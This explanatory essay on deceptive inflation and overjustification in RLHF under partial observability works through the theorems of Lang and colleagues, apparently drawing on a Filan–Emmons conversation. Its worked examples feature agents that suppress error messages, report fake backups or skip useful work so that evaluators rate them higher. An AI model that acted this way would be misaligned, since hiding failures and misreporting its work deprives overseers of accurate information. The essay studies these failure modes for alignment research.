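- π shows deceptive inflation if Ē⁺(π) > Ē⁺(π_ref) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π_ref).
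- π shows overjustification if Ē⁻(π) < Ē⁻(π_ref) and J(π) < J(π_ref).

The definition of deceptive inflation is based on Park and colleagues' verbal definition of deception as the systematic creation of false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. Higher overestimation represents the false beliefs, and higher apparent value what the policy gains from them. Emmons told Filan that, as a child, he could have deceptively inflated his performance by sweeping dirt under the couch when his parents asked him to clean the house.

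The name "overjustification" comes from psychology, where it describes people who lose their own motivation for a task when they receive an outside reward for it, and come to depend on the reward. The parallel is loose, since an agent in this model has no motivation of its own to lose. Emmons explained the word more literally, with "justification" meaning correcting an underestimate and "over" meaning doing so at the expense of the task. His example was a child who detours through the living room with a broom so that his parents, who are trying to watch television, can see that he is cleaning.

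Lang and colleagues give the example of a PhD student who meets an advisor for an hour a week. The student could report on last week's work in 15 minutes and leave the rest of the hour for planning. If the student instead spends the whole hour on the report, the advisor knows more about the work, but they have made no plans. This example fits the definition exactly only if the short report would have led the advisor to underrate the work, so that the longer one corrects an underestimate.

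Lang and colleagues use the policy with the highest true value as π_ref. Emmons explained this choice to Filan with a thought experiment in which a robot that reads a phone book aloud teaches its owner the name on page 79, which a robot that stands still does not. If the reference were the most informative policy possible, nearly every useful robot would count as deceptive. Measuring errors in returns excludes facts the owner does not care about, and using the best policy for the task as the reference avoids faulting a robot for leaving out explanations nobody needs.

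Filan pointed out that, oddly, a trained policy could count as deceptive just because it taught the user less than the best policy, which might teach a great deal as a by-product. Emmons said the team had considered letting readers choose any reference policy, but decided against publishing the definition in that form because a bad choice can change its meaning completely.

### Why a badly chosen policy must show one of them

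Let π* be a policy that maximizes true value but not apparent value, and let π_obs be a policy that maximizes apparent value but not true value. Lang and colleagues' Theorem 4.5 states that, if observations are deterministic, π_obs shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to π*.

The proof starts with a single trajectory. Whatever the evaluator thinks of it,

E⁺(s) − E⁻(s) = G_obs(s) − G(s)

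If the evaluator overestimates the trajectory, E⁻ is zero and E⁺ is the whole gap. If the evaluator underestimates it, E⁺ is zero and the gap is −E⁻. If the evaluator is right, both sides are zero. Averaging over the trajectories of any policy π gives

Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π)

Now write this equation for π_obs, subtract the same equation for π*, and rearrange:

[Ē⁺(π_obs) − Ē⁺(π*)] + [Ē⁻(π*) − Ē⁻(π_obs)] = [J_obs(π_obs) − J_obs(π*)] + [J(π*) − J(π_obs)]

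Both brackets on the right are positive, because π_obs looks better than π* but is worse. The left side is therefore positive, so at least one of its brackets is positive. If π_obs has higher overestimation Ē⁺ than π*, it also has higher J_obs, which is deceptive inflation. If it has lower underestimation Ē⁻ than π*, it also has lower J, which is overjustification.

For the CUDA agent that suppresses errors at p = 0.5, the right side is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and overestimation accounts for all 1.5 on the left side.

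The algebra does not require observations to be deterministic. That assumption only ensures that standard training maximises J_obs, which it can fail to do when the log is random.

### When two policies look equally good

The theorem assumes that π* does not have the highest apparent value. The paper's appendix restates the theorem without this condition. The proof there shows that π_obs looks at least as good as π*, but then relies on a lemma that requires π_obs to look strictly better.

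The backup example, reduced to two actions, shows that the condition is necessary. The agent either makes a real backup, worth 1, or reports a fake one, worth 0, and the evaluator is certain either way that the backup is real. Both actions have an apparent value of 1, so both are optimal for the standard learner. If it chooses the fake, the user has no backup and overestimation rises from 0 to 1. The apparent value does not rise, so this is not deceptive inflation. Underestimation is zero for both actions, so it is not overjustification either.

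Such ties are easy to produce when the evaluator sees little, because any two policies that always lead to the same logs have the same apparent value. The simplest fix is to change "higher" to "at least as high" in the apparent-value condition of the definition of deceptive inflation. The appendix version of the theorem is then correct, and the fake backup counts as deceptive inflation.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate the result in a form that avoids the problem. They call the difference J_obs(π) − J(π) the evaluation error of π and show that

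(evaluation error of π_obs) − (evaluation error of π*) ≥ J(π*) − J(π_obs)

In words, going from π* to π_obs, the evaluation error must become more favourable by at least as much as the true value falls. This follows from J_obs(π_obs) ≥ J_obs(π*) and holds even when the two observed values tie. In the fake backup example, both sides are 1. The inequality no longer separates overestimating the trained policy from underestimating the better one. Li and colleagues call the agent's gain a "deceptive advantage", but the inequality can also hold when the evaluator judges the trained policy perfectly and only underestimates the better one.

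Emmons thought that the theorem would fail with an arbitrary reference policy, and Filan suggested that listeners find a counterexample as an exercise. The CUDA example contains one. With p = 0.1, p_H = 0.9 and r = 1, training selects a policy that installs the drivers and then honestly attempts CUDA. Its true value is −2.5, while stopping after the drivers would be worth 1. Suppose the reference policy tries CUDA without the drivers and logs the failure, which is worth −5. The evaluator judges both policies correctly, so all four average errors are zero and neither definition applies, even though the selected policy is suboptimal. The lemma behind the theorem still works for any reference policy that is truly better than the trained policy but looks worse.

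### Diagnosing the CUDA agent

The apparent values of the agent that suppresses errors and the honest one differ by

J_obs(suppressing) − J_obs(honest) = (1 − p)(5 − p_H(5 + r))

A visible failure lowers the evaluator's rating of the agent by 5 points, whereas a log without an error lowers it by p_H(5 + r), the evaluator's suspicion multiplied by the suspected harm. Suppressing errors therefore looks better whenever p_H < 5/(5 + r), regardless of the success rate p.

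At r = 1 the threshold is 5/6, so an evaluator who thinks a hidden failure is four times as likely as an innocent stop still rewards the agent for hiding failures. With p = 0.5 and p_H = 0.8, suppression has an apparent value of 3.6, against 3.5 for honest logging. The average overestimation is only 0.6, down from 1.5 at p_H = 0.5, but that is enough to rank suppression above honest logging. The more the user dislikes concealment, the less suspicion it takes to prevent it, and at r = 5 the threshold falls to one half.

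Above the threshold, training selects the honest attempt. This is the right choice if p is above 1/3, because attempting CUDA is then worth more than stopping after the drivers. If p is below 1/3, the agent should stop. The table gives the values at p = 0.1 and r = 1 for a moderately and a highly suspicious evaluator.

| Policy after installing the drivers | J | J_obs at p_H = 0.5 | J_obs at p_H = 0.9 |
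|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| CUDA with errors suppressed | −3.4 | −0.7 | −2.86 |
| CUDA with ordinary logging | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |

The moderately suspicious evaluator trains the agent to hide failures. Compared with stopping, hiding failures raises Ē⁺ from 0 to 2.7 and apparent value from −2 to −0.7, so it is deceptive inflation.

The highly suspicious evaluator trains the agent to attempt an installation that fails nine times in ten. The agent benefits because the error message shows that it hid nothing, whereas stopping would leave a log that looks as if it had hidden a failure. The average underestimation Ē⁻ falls from 5.4 to 0 and the true value falls from 1 to −2.5, so this is overjustification. It is not deceptive inflation, because the evaluator overestimates neither policy.

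Training never selects stopping, however suspicious the evaluator is. The apparent value of suppression exceeds that of stopping by p(10 + p_H(5 + r)), which is positive whenever CUDA has any chance of working. This is because a hidden attempt leaves the same log as stopping if it fails and a much better one if it succeeds.

Filan asked how much anyone should worry about overjustification, since an agent that makes an effort to keep its user informed sounds good, particularly to people who want to design a better agent next time. Emmons agreed that it is not really a new danger. He described it as a tax on caution, and as evidence of a force in training that works against deception, because an agent that benefits from a good opinion also benefits from revealing its good work. In the CUDA example, the agent loses 3.5 points per episode. Whether that is too much depends on what G, the return,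 includes. If the user values the knowledge for its own sake or for later projects, G should already include that value, and some of what looks like overjustification would be optimal.

Filan also compared overjustification to costly signalling in economics, in which people give up something to prove a quality they really have. Emmons said the two differ because the signaller in economics bears the loss, while in overjustification the user bears it and the agent gets the better rating.

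### Paying for a longer log

In a second example by Lang and colleagues, the agent installs Python and then either stops or installs NumPy, a package for numerical work. With default settings, the NumPy installer logs only errors, so a successful installation adds nothing to the log. With the `--verbose` flag, it also prints a long report when it succeeds, which the user would rather not read.

Python's own reward is the same for all three choices, so we can leave it out. A quiet success is then worth 5, a success with a long report is worth 5 − r, a failure is worth −1, and stopping is worth 0. Only the log that mentions Python and nothing else is ambiguous. It can mean that NumPy installed quietly or that the agent stopped. The evaluator gives the quiet install probability p_D, so it expects a return of 5p_D from this log. It judges every other log correctly.

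| Policy after installing Python | J | J_obs | Ē⁺ | Ē⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 5p_D | 5p_D | 0 |
| NumPy, default logging | 6p − 1 | 5p·p_D − (1 − p) | 0 | 5p(1 − p_D) |
| NumPy, verbose logging | p(6 − r) − 1 | p(6 − r) − 1 | 0 | 0 |

At p = 0.5 and r = 1, the true values are 0 for stopping, 2 for default logging and 1.5 for verbose logging. The user wants default logging, but training never selects it, because for any p below 1 the apparent value of stopping is higher by (1 − p)(5p_D + 1). An agent that stops leaves the same log as a quiet success and never risks a visible failure. Training therefore selects either stopping or verbose logging. It selects stopping if 5p_D > p(6 − r) − 1, which here means p_D > 0.3.

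A distrustful evaluator with p_D = 0.1 gives stopping an apparent value of 0.5 and verbose logging an apparent value of 1.5. The agent therefore chooses verbose logging, which leaves the user half a point worse off than default logging would. Ē⁻ falls from 2.25 to 0, so this is overjustification.

A trusting evaluator with p_D = 0.9 gives stopping an apparent value of 4.5, against 1.75 for default and 1.5 for verbose logging. The agent skips NumPy, but the evaluator credits it with the installation. Overestimation rises from 0 to 4.5 and apparent value also rises, so this is deceptive inflation, as Lang and colleagues say.

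It is also overjustification by the paper's definition. The paper's discussion omits this, but a results table elsewhere in the paper marks both. With default logging, the evaluator slightly underrates the quiet successes, so Ē⁻ is 0.25. An agent that stops has no successes to underrate, so its Ē⁻ is zero, and its true value is lower. Yet it has justified nothing and given up no reward to produce evidence. The CUDA agent that hides failures at p = 0.1 also counts as overjustifying, because the evaluator would have underrated it for stopping.

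The formal definition of overjustification thus covers more than its name suggests. A policy can meet it just by avoiding good work that the evaluator might miss. In such cases it helps to compare the sizes of the two changes, which is similar to Filan's suggestion to measure how much a policy inflates and not only whether it does. For the agent that skips NumPy, overestimation rises by 4.5 and underestimation falls by 0.25, so inflation accounts for nearly all of the 4.75 total. That total equals the rise of 2.75 in apparent value plus the loss of 2 in true value, as it must by the proof.

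### What the errors show about a single policy

Both definitions compare two policies, so one cannot tell from a single policy's errors whether it is a good choice. Lang and colleagues use an example with four end states to show that every combination is possible. States a and b look the same to the evaluator, as do c and d, and the evaluator thinks the two states in each pair are equally likely. The agent picks a state, but one of its actions sometimes leads to a different state from the one it picked. The paper gives only the order of the rewards, and the table uses numbers that fit that order.

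| Rewards of a, b, c, d | Unreliable action | Action selected | Its true value | Its apparent value | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, −10, 2, 1 | d leads to b 5% of the time | c | 2 | 1.5 | a, worth 3 |
| 3, −10, 2, 4 | d leads to b 5% of the time | c | 2 | 3 | d, worth 3.3 |
| 4, 2, 1, 0 | a leads to d 60% of the time | b | 2 | 3 | b |
| 4, 2, 1, 0 | b leads to d 60% of the time | a | 4 | 3 | a |

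With the rewards in the top row, training leads the agent to choose c, which is a bad choice but better than it looks to the evaluator. The evaluator rejects a because it resembles b, which is disastrous. Raising the reward of d from 1 to 4 changes neither the agent's choice nor the reason for it, but c now looks better than it is because the evaluator may mistake it for d. In the third case, b is the agent's best option, even though the evaluator overrates it by a full point.

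Auditors who compare ratings with full records of what a trained agent did will find any overestimation. But they would miss the problem with the overjustifying CUDA agent, because its ratings are exactly right. A better policy was available but looked worse, and the records of the agent's own episodes don't include that policy.

A diagnosis also doesn't imply that the agent caused what it hides. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, chance decides how an episode begins. The original is abstract, but it can be illustrated with a maintenance agent. Some nights begin with a damaged disk (worth −5 to the user), some with routine maintenance (worth 1), and the rest with the machine idle (worth 0). After finding damage, the agent can either do the routine maintenance or go idle immediately. Routine maintenance always leads to idling. The log shows only whether the machine was busy or idle.

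Doing the maintenance makes a bad night worth −4 instead of −5. But a log shows two busy periods only if the disk was damaged, so the evaluator values that log at −4. A log with one busy period could also come from routine maintenance. If the evaluator thinks the two explanations are equally likely, it values that log at 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 1 = −2. Training therefore teaches the agent to skip useful work to hide a fault it didn't cause.

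If both signs are reversed, the unusual start is worth 5 and the extra step is worth −1. The agent then takes the extra step to prove that the unusual start happened. This makes the night worth 4 to the user instead of 5, but the evaluator rates it higher than the 2 it would give the ambiguous log. Lang and colleagues call the earlier result deceptive inflation and this one overjustification.

### Whether the theorem is only bookkeeping

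The theorem's proof never uses the fact that G_obs comes from an evaluator's beliefs. A company might instead reward an agent for the number of commands it runs. We could call any excess of this score over the true return "overestimation" and any shortfall "underestimation". If the agent with the highest score is not the best agent by true return, then, apart from ties, it must again have more "overestimation" or less "underestimation" than the best agent, even though nobody has overestimated anything. The theorem therefore seems to show only that a proxy can differ from its target in two directions.

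Filan raised a milder version of this point, suggesting that the trade-off might apply to any alignment method in which people do not understand everything that is going on. Emmons agreed that the mathematics probably requires only a difference between how good the world is and how good a person thinks it is. RLHF becomes relevant when one asks what training maximises. Emmons saw this generality as a reason to look for a broader framework. Filan added that people who choose whatever looks best to them would face the same trade-off even without a machine optimised to impress them.

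The objection is right that the theorem alone does not predict which failure will occur or how large it will be, and the inequality of Li and colleagues is the same kind of rearrangement. The predictions come from the underlying model. G_obs is the evaluator's average of the true returns of the trajectories they consider possible, so a log's apparent return must lie between the lowest and highest of those returns. If only one trajectory fits the log, an evaluator who considers only trajectories that fit makes no error. An arbitrary proxy would not guarantee this. The thresholds of 5/6 and 0.3 follow from the beliefs and rewards in the two examples, and experiments could contradict them.

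The distinction between the errors also matters when trying to fix them. At p = 0.5, raising the evaluator's suspicion from 0.5 to 0.9 stops the CUDA agent from hiding failures. At p = 0.1, the same change also stops the hiding, but the agent performs a pointless installation instead.

### Whether deceptive inflation is deception

Many philosophers would object to the word "deceptive", because on the standard view, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) summarises it, deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to believe something false. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) adds that a deceiver must privately have an accurate picture of the facts, and urges researchers who cannot show this by experiment to be careful with mentalistic terms.

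In 2023, Ward and colleagues proposed a formal definition of deception that requires intention. In the version given in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026), an agent S deceives T about a proposition if S intentionally causes T's decision, T believes the proposition, the proposition is false, and S does not believe it. An agent counts as believing a proposition if it acts as though the proposition is true and would act differently if it observed that the proposition was false.

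Emmons told Filan that the team deliberately defined deceptive inflation without reference to the agent's internal processes. If an agent finds by trial and error that some behaviour makes people overrate it, and keeps doing it for that reason, he is content to call it deception. The verdict can therefore depend on how badly the evaluator reasons. If a robot opens a refrigerator door and its owner somehow concludes that it has cleaned the house, the definition can count that as deception. Emmons replied that the definition matches ordinary usage best for policies produced by optimisation. Nothing in training would particularly favour a harmless door-opening unless it earned better ratings.

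*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) illustrates what can go wrong without such a restriction. In its example, a program flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit doing so. A quarter of the time it makes an illegal trade and denies it, although nothing in the program selects the denial for its effect on anyone. Shkolnikov considers Park and colleagues' definition useful for classifying risks but too coarse to show why a system behaved as it did. The same applies to deceptive inflation, which is based on that definition. Lang and colleagues' theorem concerns only policies with the highest apparent value, but their definition can be applied to any policy, including one that flips coins.

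The CUDA agent is a harder case than the coins, because training selected the suppression for its effect on the evaluator. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) uses a scale from animal research that helps to classify it. Passive deception is a matter of appearance, like a stick insect's camouflage. Conditioned deception is a habit learned because it works. Tactical deception is an action taken for its effect on another's mind. An agent that suppresses errors because training rewarded doing so is at the conditioned level. The paper focuses on detecting tactical deception, so a detector that met its aims might miss this agent.

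A behavioural test could show whether an agent intends an outcome. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an agent intends an outcome if another action would become just as good for the agent once the outcome was guaranteed under that action. For example, someone who waters plants to make them grow would stop if the plants were certain to grow anyway.

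For the CUDA agent at p = 0.5, with J_obs as its goal, the outcome being tested is a log without an error message after a failure. If ordinary logging also guaranteed such a log, its apparent value would rise from 3.5 to 4.5, matching suppression, so the clean log is intended. The extra annoyance that concealment causes the user is a side effect, because guaranteeing it under ordinary logging would not make ordinary logging look any better.

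This calculation treats J_obs as the agent's goal, but J_obs is the objective of the training process, and the trained policy may be only a habit. An experimenter could test this by changing the machine so that error messages never reach the user, giving the agent a small reason to prefer ordinary logging, and checking whether it still redirects the messages to /dev/null without further training. If it does, it is probably following a habit. If it switches to ordinary logging at once, that is evidence that it had been redirecting errors to keep the log clean.

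Even a clear result would not show whether the agent meets the stricter definitions. The agent decides to suppress errors before it knows whether the installation will fail, so it has no known failure to conceal when it acts. At p_H = 0.5, the evaluator also has no false belief. They think a hidden failure and an innocent stop are equally likely, and they overrate the failure because they are unsure which happened. So under the 2023 definition by Ward and colleagues, it is doubtful that the agent has deceived anyone about whether it tried, whatever it intended.

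## Testing whether the true return can be recovered from feedback

A belief-aware learner avoids the standard learner's mistake by using the belief matrix B to interpret feedback. But the evaluator's choices may fit several return functions with different best policies, in which case the learner cannot tell which policy is best, even with a perfect model of the evaluator. Lang and colleagues derive exactly when this happens, assuming unlimited feedback and a learner that knows B perfectly.

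In the CUDA agent example, when the log shows that the drivers and CUDA both work, the evaluator does not know whether the agent had suppressed error messages, so their opinion of the log is an average over the two cases. Even unlimited comparisons reveal only this average, not the value of each case.

### Compatible returns, and the two matrices

A return function G̃ is feedback-compatible if an evaluator with returns G̃ and the same beliefs as the real evaluator would make every choice between logs with the same probability. The true return function G is always compatible. If other return functions are also compatible, no amount of feedback can rule them out.

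A compatible return function must also come from some reward function. Lang and colleagues write Γ for the matrix that turns rewards into returns. It has a row for each trajectory and a column for each state, and each entry counts the trajectory's visits to that state, with later visits discounted. For example, an agent that installs the drivers and then stops passes through S, I, T and T. With γ = 1, the row for this trajectory has 1 for S, 1 for I, 2 for T and 0 elsewhere, so its entry in Γ·R is R(S) + R(I) + 2R(T).

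The image of Γ, written im Γ, is the set of all return functions that some reward function produces. In the CUDA example, installing the drivers replaces one step in state T with one step in state I. For any return function in im Γ, this replacement must therefore add the same amount to the return whether the agent then stops, fails visibly or fails out of sight.

The kernel of B, ker B, is the set of changes to the returns that leave the evaluator's opinion of every log the same. If the evaluator thinks two explanations of a log are equally likely, adding 1 to the return of one and subtracting 1 from the other is such a change. When the evaluator considers only trajectories that fit the log, a log with k possible explanations allows k − 1 independent changes. Three of the CUDA logs have two explanations each, so ker B has three dimensions.

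The ambiguity is ker B ∩ im Γ, the set of changes that are invisible to the evaluator and correspond to some change in the rewards.

### What feedback determines

Lang and colleagues' Theorem 5.2 states that a return function G̃ is feedback-compatible if and only if

G̃ = G + G′ + c

where G′ is in the ambiguity and c is a constant.

To prove it, suppose that G̃ is compatible. The sigmoid never gives the same probability for two different inputs, so the expected returns of any two logs o and o′ must differ by the same amount under G̃ as under G:

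(B·G̃)(o) − (B·G̃)(o′) = (B·G)(o) − (B·G)(o′)

Keep o′ fixed and let o run over all logs. B·G̃ then exceeds B·G by the same constant c for every log. Each row of B sums to 1, so averaging a constant over the evaluator's beliefs gives the same constant back, and therefore

B·(G̃ − G − c) = 0

So G′ = G̃ − G − c is in ker B. It is also in im Γ, because G̃, G and the constant c all come from reward functions. In the CUDA example, where every episode has four states and γ is 1, a reward of c/4 in every state gives a return of c.

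For the other direction, B·(G + G′ + c) = B·G + c for any G′ in the ambiguity and any constant c. Every log's value changes by c, so the differences between logs stay the same, and so do the choice probabilities.

The return is therefore identifiable exactly when the ambiguity contains only zero. If the evaluator sees everything, ker B is already zero, which gives the older result for full observation. Unlike potential shaping, elements of the ambiguity change some returns and not others, so they can change which policy is best.

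### A test with two ranks

The rank of a matrix is the number of its rows that do not follow from the others by adding, subtracting and rescaling. The rank of Γ counts the independent ways in which returns can vary at all. The rank of B·Γ counts how many of these still make a difference to the evaluator's opinions. What B loses on the way is the ambiguity:

dimension of the ambiguity = rank(Γ) − rank(B·Γ)

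The return is therefore identifiable exactly when the two ranks are equal, which any linear algebra package can check for a small model.

Lang and colleagues also give two conditions that are sufficient but not necessary.

| Condition | In terms of ranks | What feedback then determines |
|---|---|---|
| ker B = {0} | rank(B) = number of trajectories | the return |
| ker(B·Γ) = {0} | rank(B·Γ) = number of states | the return and the reward of each state |
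| ker B ∩ im Γ = {0} | rank(B·Γ) = rank(Γ) | the return |

All of this holds up to an added constant. Neither of the upper two conditions implies the other. For example, ker B can be zero while ker(B·Γ) is not. Suppose state a always leads to state b and the episode then ends. An evaluator who sees both states loses no information, so ker B is zero. But adding 1 to the reward of a and subtracting 1/γ from the reward of b leaves the only return unchanged, so ker(B·Γ) is nonzero.

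The condition ker B = {0} rarely helps with software logs. If observations are deterministic and at least two trajectories produce the same log, there are fewer logs than trajectories, so B must lose information. Whether that loss matters depends on Γ.

### The CUDA example fails the test

For the CUDA example, B·Γ lists how many steps the evaluator expects the agent spent in each state, given the log. As before, p_H is the suspicion of a hidden failure, and p_W is the probability of ordinary logging after a success.

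| Log | S | I | W | W_H | L | L_H | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | p_H | 3 − p_H |
| error | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| drivers | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | p_H | 2 − p_H |
| drivers, error | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| drivers, CUDA | 1 | 1 | p_W | 1 − p_W | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The row for "drivers" has one more step in I and one fewer in T than the row for the empty log, and the row for "drivers, error" differs from the row for "error" in the same way. One of these four rows therefore follows from the other three, and the rank is 4. In Γ, the same difference appears three times, for agents that then stop, fail visibly or fail out of sight. Two of its eight rows are therefore redundant, so its rank is 6, and the ambiguity has two dimensions.

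Along one dimension, if p_W = 0.5, the learner can add any amount to the return of a success with suppressed errors and subtract the same amount from the return of a success with ordinary logging. Lang and colleagues point out that a compatible reward for success with suppressed errors can be arbitrarily high, so a learner with a correct model of the evaluator may still train the agent to suppress errors.

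Along the other dimension, the returns of hidden failures and innocent stops change in opposite directions. If p_H = 0.5, the learner can add an amount to the returns of both hidden failures and subtract the same amount from the returns of both stops, with and without the drivers, and the evaluator's opinions of the two ambiguous logs will stay at −3 and −2.

The next table gives the value of each policy under the true return and under three other compatible returns, for p = 0.5, r = 1 and p_H = p_W = 0.5. The best policy under each return is in bold.

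| Policy | True return | Success: 4 moved to suppressed errors | Stops raised by 4, hidden failures lowered by 4 | Hidden failures raised by 20, stops lowered by 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 0 | 0 | 4 | −20 |
| CUDA without drivers, ordinary logging | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| CUDA without drivers, errors suppressed | −6 | −6 | −10 | **14** |
| Drivers, then stop | 1 | 1 | **5** | −19 |
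| Drivers, then CUDA with errors suppressed | 3 | **5** | 1 | 13 |
| Drivers, then CUDA with ordinary logging | **3.5** | 1.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

All four columns fit every choice the evaluator will make. In the last column, the learner concludes that the evaluator likes hidden failures and hates agents that stop. It then prefers to attempt an installation that cannot succeed and hide the errors, which is the worst of the six policies by the evaluator's true values.

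Lang and colleagues describe only the trade between the two kinds of success. The trade between hidden failures and stops exists because the evaluator is equally suspicious of the empty log and the log that mentions only the drivers. If the evaluator is more suspicious of one than the other, the rank of B·Γ rises to 5 and this trade disappears.

This is because the learner can now compare the same harm at two different weights. Suppose the suspicion is 0.5 for the empty log and 0.6 for the log that mentions only the drivers, and the evaluator values these logs at −3 and −2.6. The drivers themselves add 1, which is the difference between the two logs with visible errors, worth −5 and −4. But the value rises by only 0.4, so the extra 0.1 of suspicion must account for the missing 0.6. A hidden failure is therefore worth 0.6/0.1 = 6 less than stopping, which is correct. If the suspicions were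 equal, the same calculation would give 0/0, and the learner couldn't determine the harm from it.

Different environments can also provide such comparisons. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* that even unlimited feedback in a single environment leaves some ambiguity about the reward, and that environments with different dynamics can constrain it further. Their evaluators see whole trajectories, but the same idea applies when evaluators see only part of what happened. If the evaluator is more suspicious of the agent on one machine than on another but has the same values for both, the learner can compare an empty log with a visible error on each machine and calculate the harm of a hidden failure from the difference between the two comparisons. The trade between the two kinds of success would remain unless p_W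 also changed.

### The NumPy example passes it

In the NumPy example, the one ambiguous log mentions only Python, since stopping and a quiet installation both produce it. There are five logs for six trajectories, including one in which the agent tries NumPy without Python and fails. B must therefore lose one dimension, but this time the change in return that it maps to zero is not in im Γ.

Γ and B·Γ both have rank 5. In Γ, installing Python makes the same difference whether the agent then stops or fails, so one of the six rows is redundant. This redundancy disappears in B·Γ because, when the log mentions only Python, the evaluator assigns probability p_D to NumPy having been installed quietly. The difference between that log and the empty one therefore includes p_D times the value of NumPy as well as the value of Python.

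To recover the return, the learner first finds the worth of Python by comparing a visible NumPy failure with and without Python. It then subtracts this from the difference between the Python log and the empty log, which leaves 5p_D. For the distrustful evaluator with p_D = 0.1, the remainder is 0.5, and dividing it by p_D gives 5, the true worth of a quiet installation. This works for any p_D above zero, but an evaluator who never considers a quiet installation gives no information about its worth.

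The example also fails both stricter conditions, because B has fewer rows than columns and Γ has fewer independent columns than there are states. Of the three tests, only the one that uses rank(Γ) shows that the return is identifiable.

The result depends on a trajectory that no sensible agent would produce, in which the agent tries to install NumPy before Python. Without it, the learner has no separate estimate of what Python is worth. The rank of Γ is still 5, but the rank of B·Γ falls to 4. The learner could then raise the return of stopping after Python and lower the return of a quiet installation without contradicting any feedback.

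Identifying the return also depends on assuming that a failed NumPy installation is equally bad with and without Python. A modeller who thought the user might mind one more than the other would use two failure states, and the ambiguity would return. The evaluator would give the same feedback in both versions of the model, so the return is identifiable here partly because of an assumption about the user's values. Anyone who runs the rank test should check whether merging two states made it succeed.

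### Noisy and look-alike observations

Random observations do not by themselves prevent recovery. Consider a status light that reports whether a toolkit works and is right two times in three. A working toolkit is worth 2 and a broken one −1. An evaluator who initially thinks both equally likely, and reasons by Bayes' rule, has these beliefs:

| The light reports | Broken | Working |
|---|---|---|
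| "broken" | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| "working" | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The evaluator values the report "broken" at 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 2 = 0 and "working" at 1/3 × (−1) + 2/3 × 2 = 1. The noise has shrunk a gap of 3 to a gap of 1. But this belief matrix has an inverse. If V stands for the evaluator's opinion of a report, then

G(broken) = 2V("broken") − V("working") = −1

G(working) = 2V("working") − V("broken") = 2

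The numbers are from an example by Lang and colleagues, who use two abstract actions. If the light were right only half the time, both rows would be the same and the matrix would have no inverse.

One might expect recovery to work whenever each outcome produces its own pattern of signals. Lang and colleagues give a counterexample with three outcomes, which we can picture as a light with three colours:

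| Outcome | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| y | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| z | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 |

Anyone who watched the light many times after the same outcome could tell which outcome it was. But the row for z is the average of the rows for x and y, so z gives each color the same probability as a fair coin flip between x and y would. If the evaluator initially thinks all three outcomes equally likely, then after seeing green it assigns x, y and z probabilities of 4/9, 2/9 and 3/9. Adding 1 to the returns of x and y and subtracting 2 from that of z therefore leaves the expected return after green unchanged, since 4/9 + 2/9 − 6/9 = 0. The same holds for yellow and red, so the learner cannot rule out this change.

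The evaluator in this example judges each outcome after a single signal. Two independent signals would be enough, because the light shows green twice with probability 16/64 after x, 4/64 after y and 9/64 after z, and 9/64 is not the average of the other two.

An evaluator can also use timing to distinguish states that look the same. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, the evaluator can recognise a state s, but s′ and s″ look the same. From s, the agent is equally likely to enter s′ or s″. At each step, it stays in s′ with probability p and in s″ with probability 1 − p, and otherwise returns to s. The evaluator knows these probabilities and the policy.

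Suppose that s′ is a slow download, worth 1 per step, and s″ is the deletion of files the user needs, worth −1 per step. The log is silent during both. Let p = 0.8, so downloads tend to last and deletions are usually quick. After one step of silence, the evaluator gives the download a probability of 0.2 and values the log at 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, compared with 0 for an agent that stayed in s. After two steps of silence, the evaluator thinks the two are equally likely. Two steps of downloading are worth 2 and two steps of deletion are worth −2, so the value is 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.

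The learner knows these beliefs, so it has two equations for the two unknown rewards:

0.2R(s′) + 0.8R(s″) = −0.6

R(s′) + R(s″) = 0

The only solution is 1 and −1. If p were 0.5, the length of a silence would give no information about its cause, and the two equations would be equivalent.

In this case even the state rewards are identifiable, although B loses information about some return functions that no reward function could produce. But this holds only if the evaluator draws the right conclusions from delays. If the evaluator thought the two causes equally likely after every silence, the feedback would reveal only the sum of the two rewards, however different the delays were.

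### When the learner does not know what the evaluator saw

The theorem assumes that the learner knows which logs the evaluator compared. If observations are random and nobody stores them, the learner has only an average frequency for each pair of trajectories:

P(s ≻ s′) = Σ_o Σ_o′ P_O(o | s) P_O(o′ | s′) P(o ≻ o′)

The learner then has to work out the choice probabilities for the logs from those for the trajectories, and apply B as before. Lang and colleagues put the observation probabilities in a matrix O, with a row for each trajectory and a column for each log. The learner can undo the averaging if the rank of O equals the number of logs (their Theorem C.9). If the ambiguity is also zero, the return is identifiable.

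With the unreliable status light, the evaluator prefers the report "working" to "broken" with probability σ(1) ≈ 0.731. But the learner knows only whether the toolkit worked. When a working toolkit is compared with a broken one, the light is right about both in 4/9 of cases, wrong about both in 1/9, and gives the same report for both in 4/9. The evaluator therefore prefers the working toolkit with probability

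4/9 × 0.731 + 1/9 × 0.269 + 4/9 × 0.5 ≈ 0.577

A standard learner would convert this frequency to a gap of 0.31. A learner that knows O finds that the light has shrunk the frequency's distance from 0.5 to a third of its original size, so it multiplies the remaining 0.077 by 3 and adds the result to 0.5 to get 0.731. It then applies the inverse sigmoid to get a gap of 1 between the two reports, and uses B to convert that into the true gap of 3 between the outcomes.

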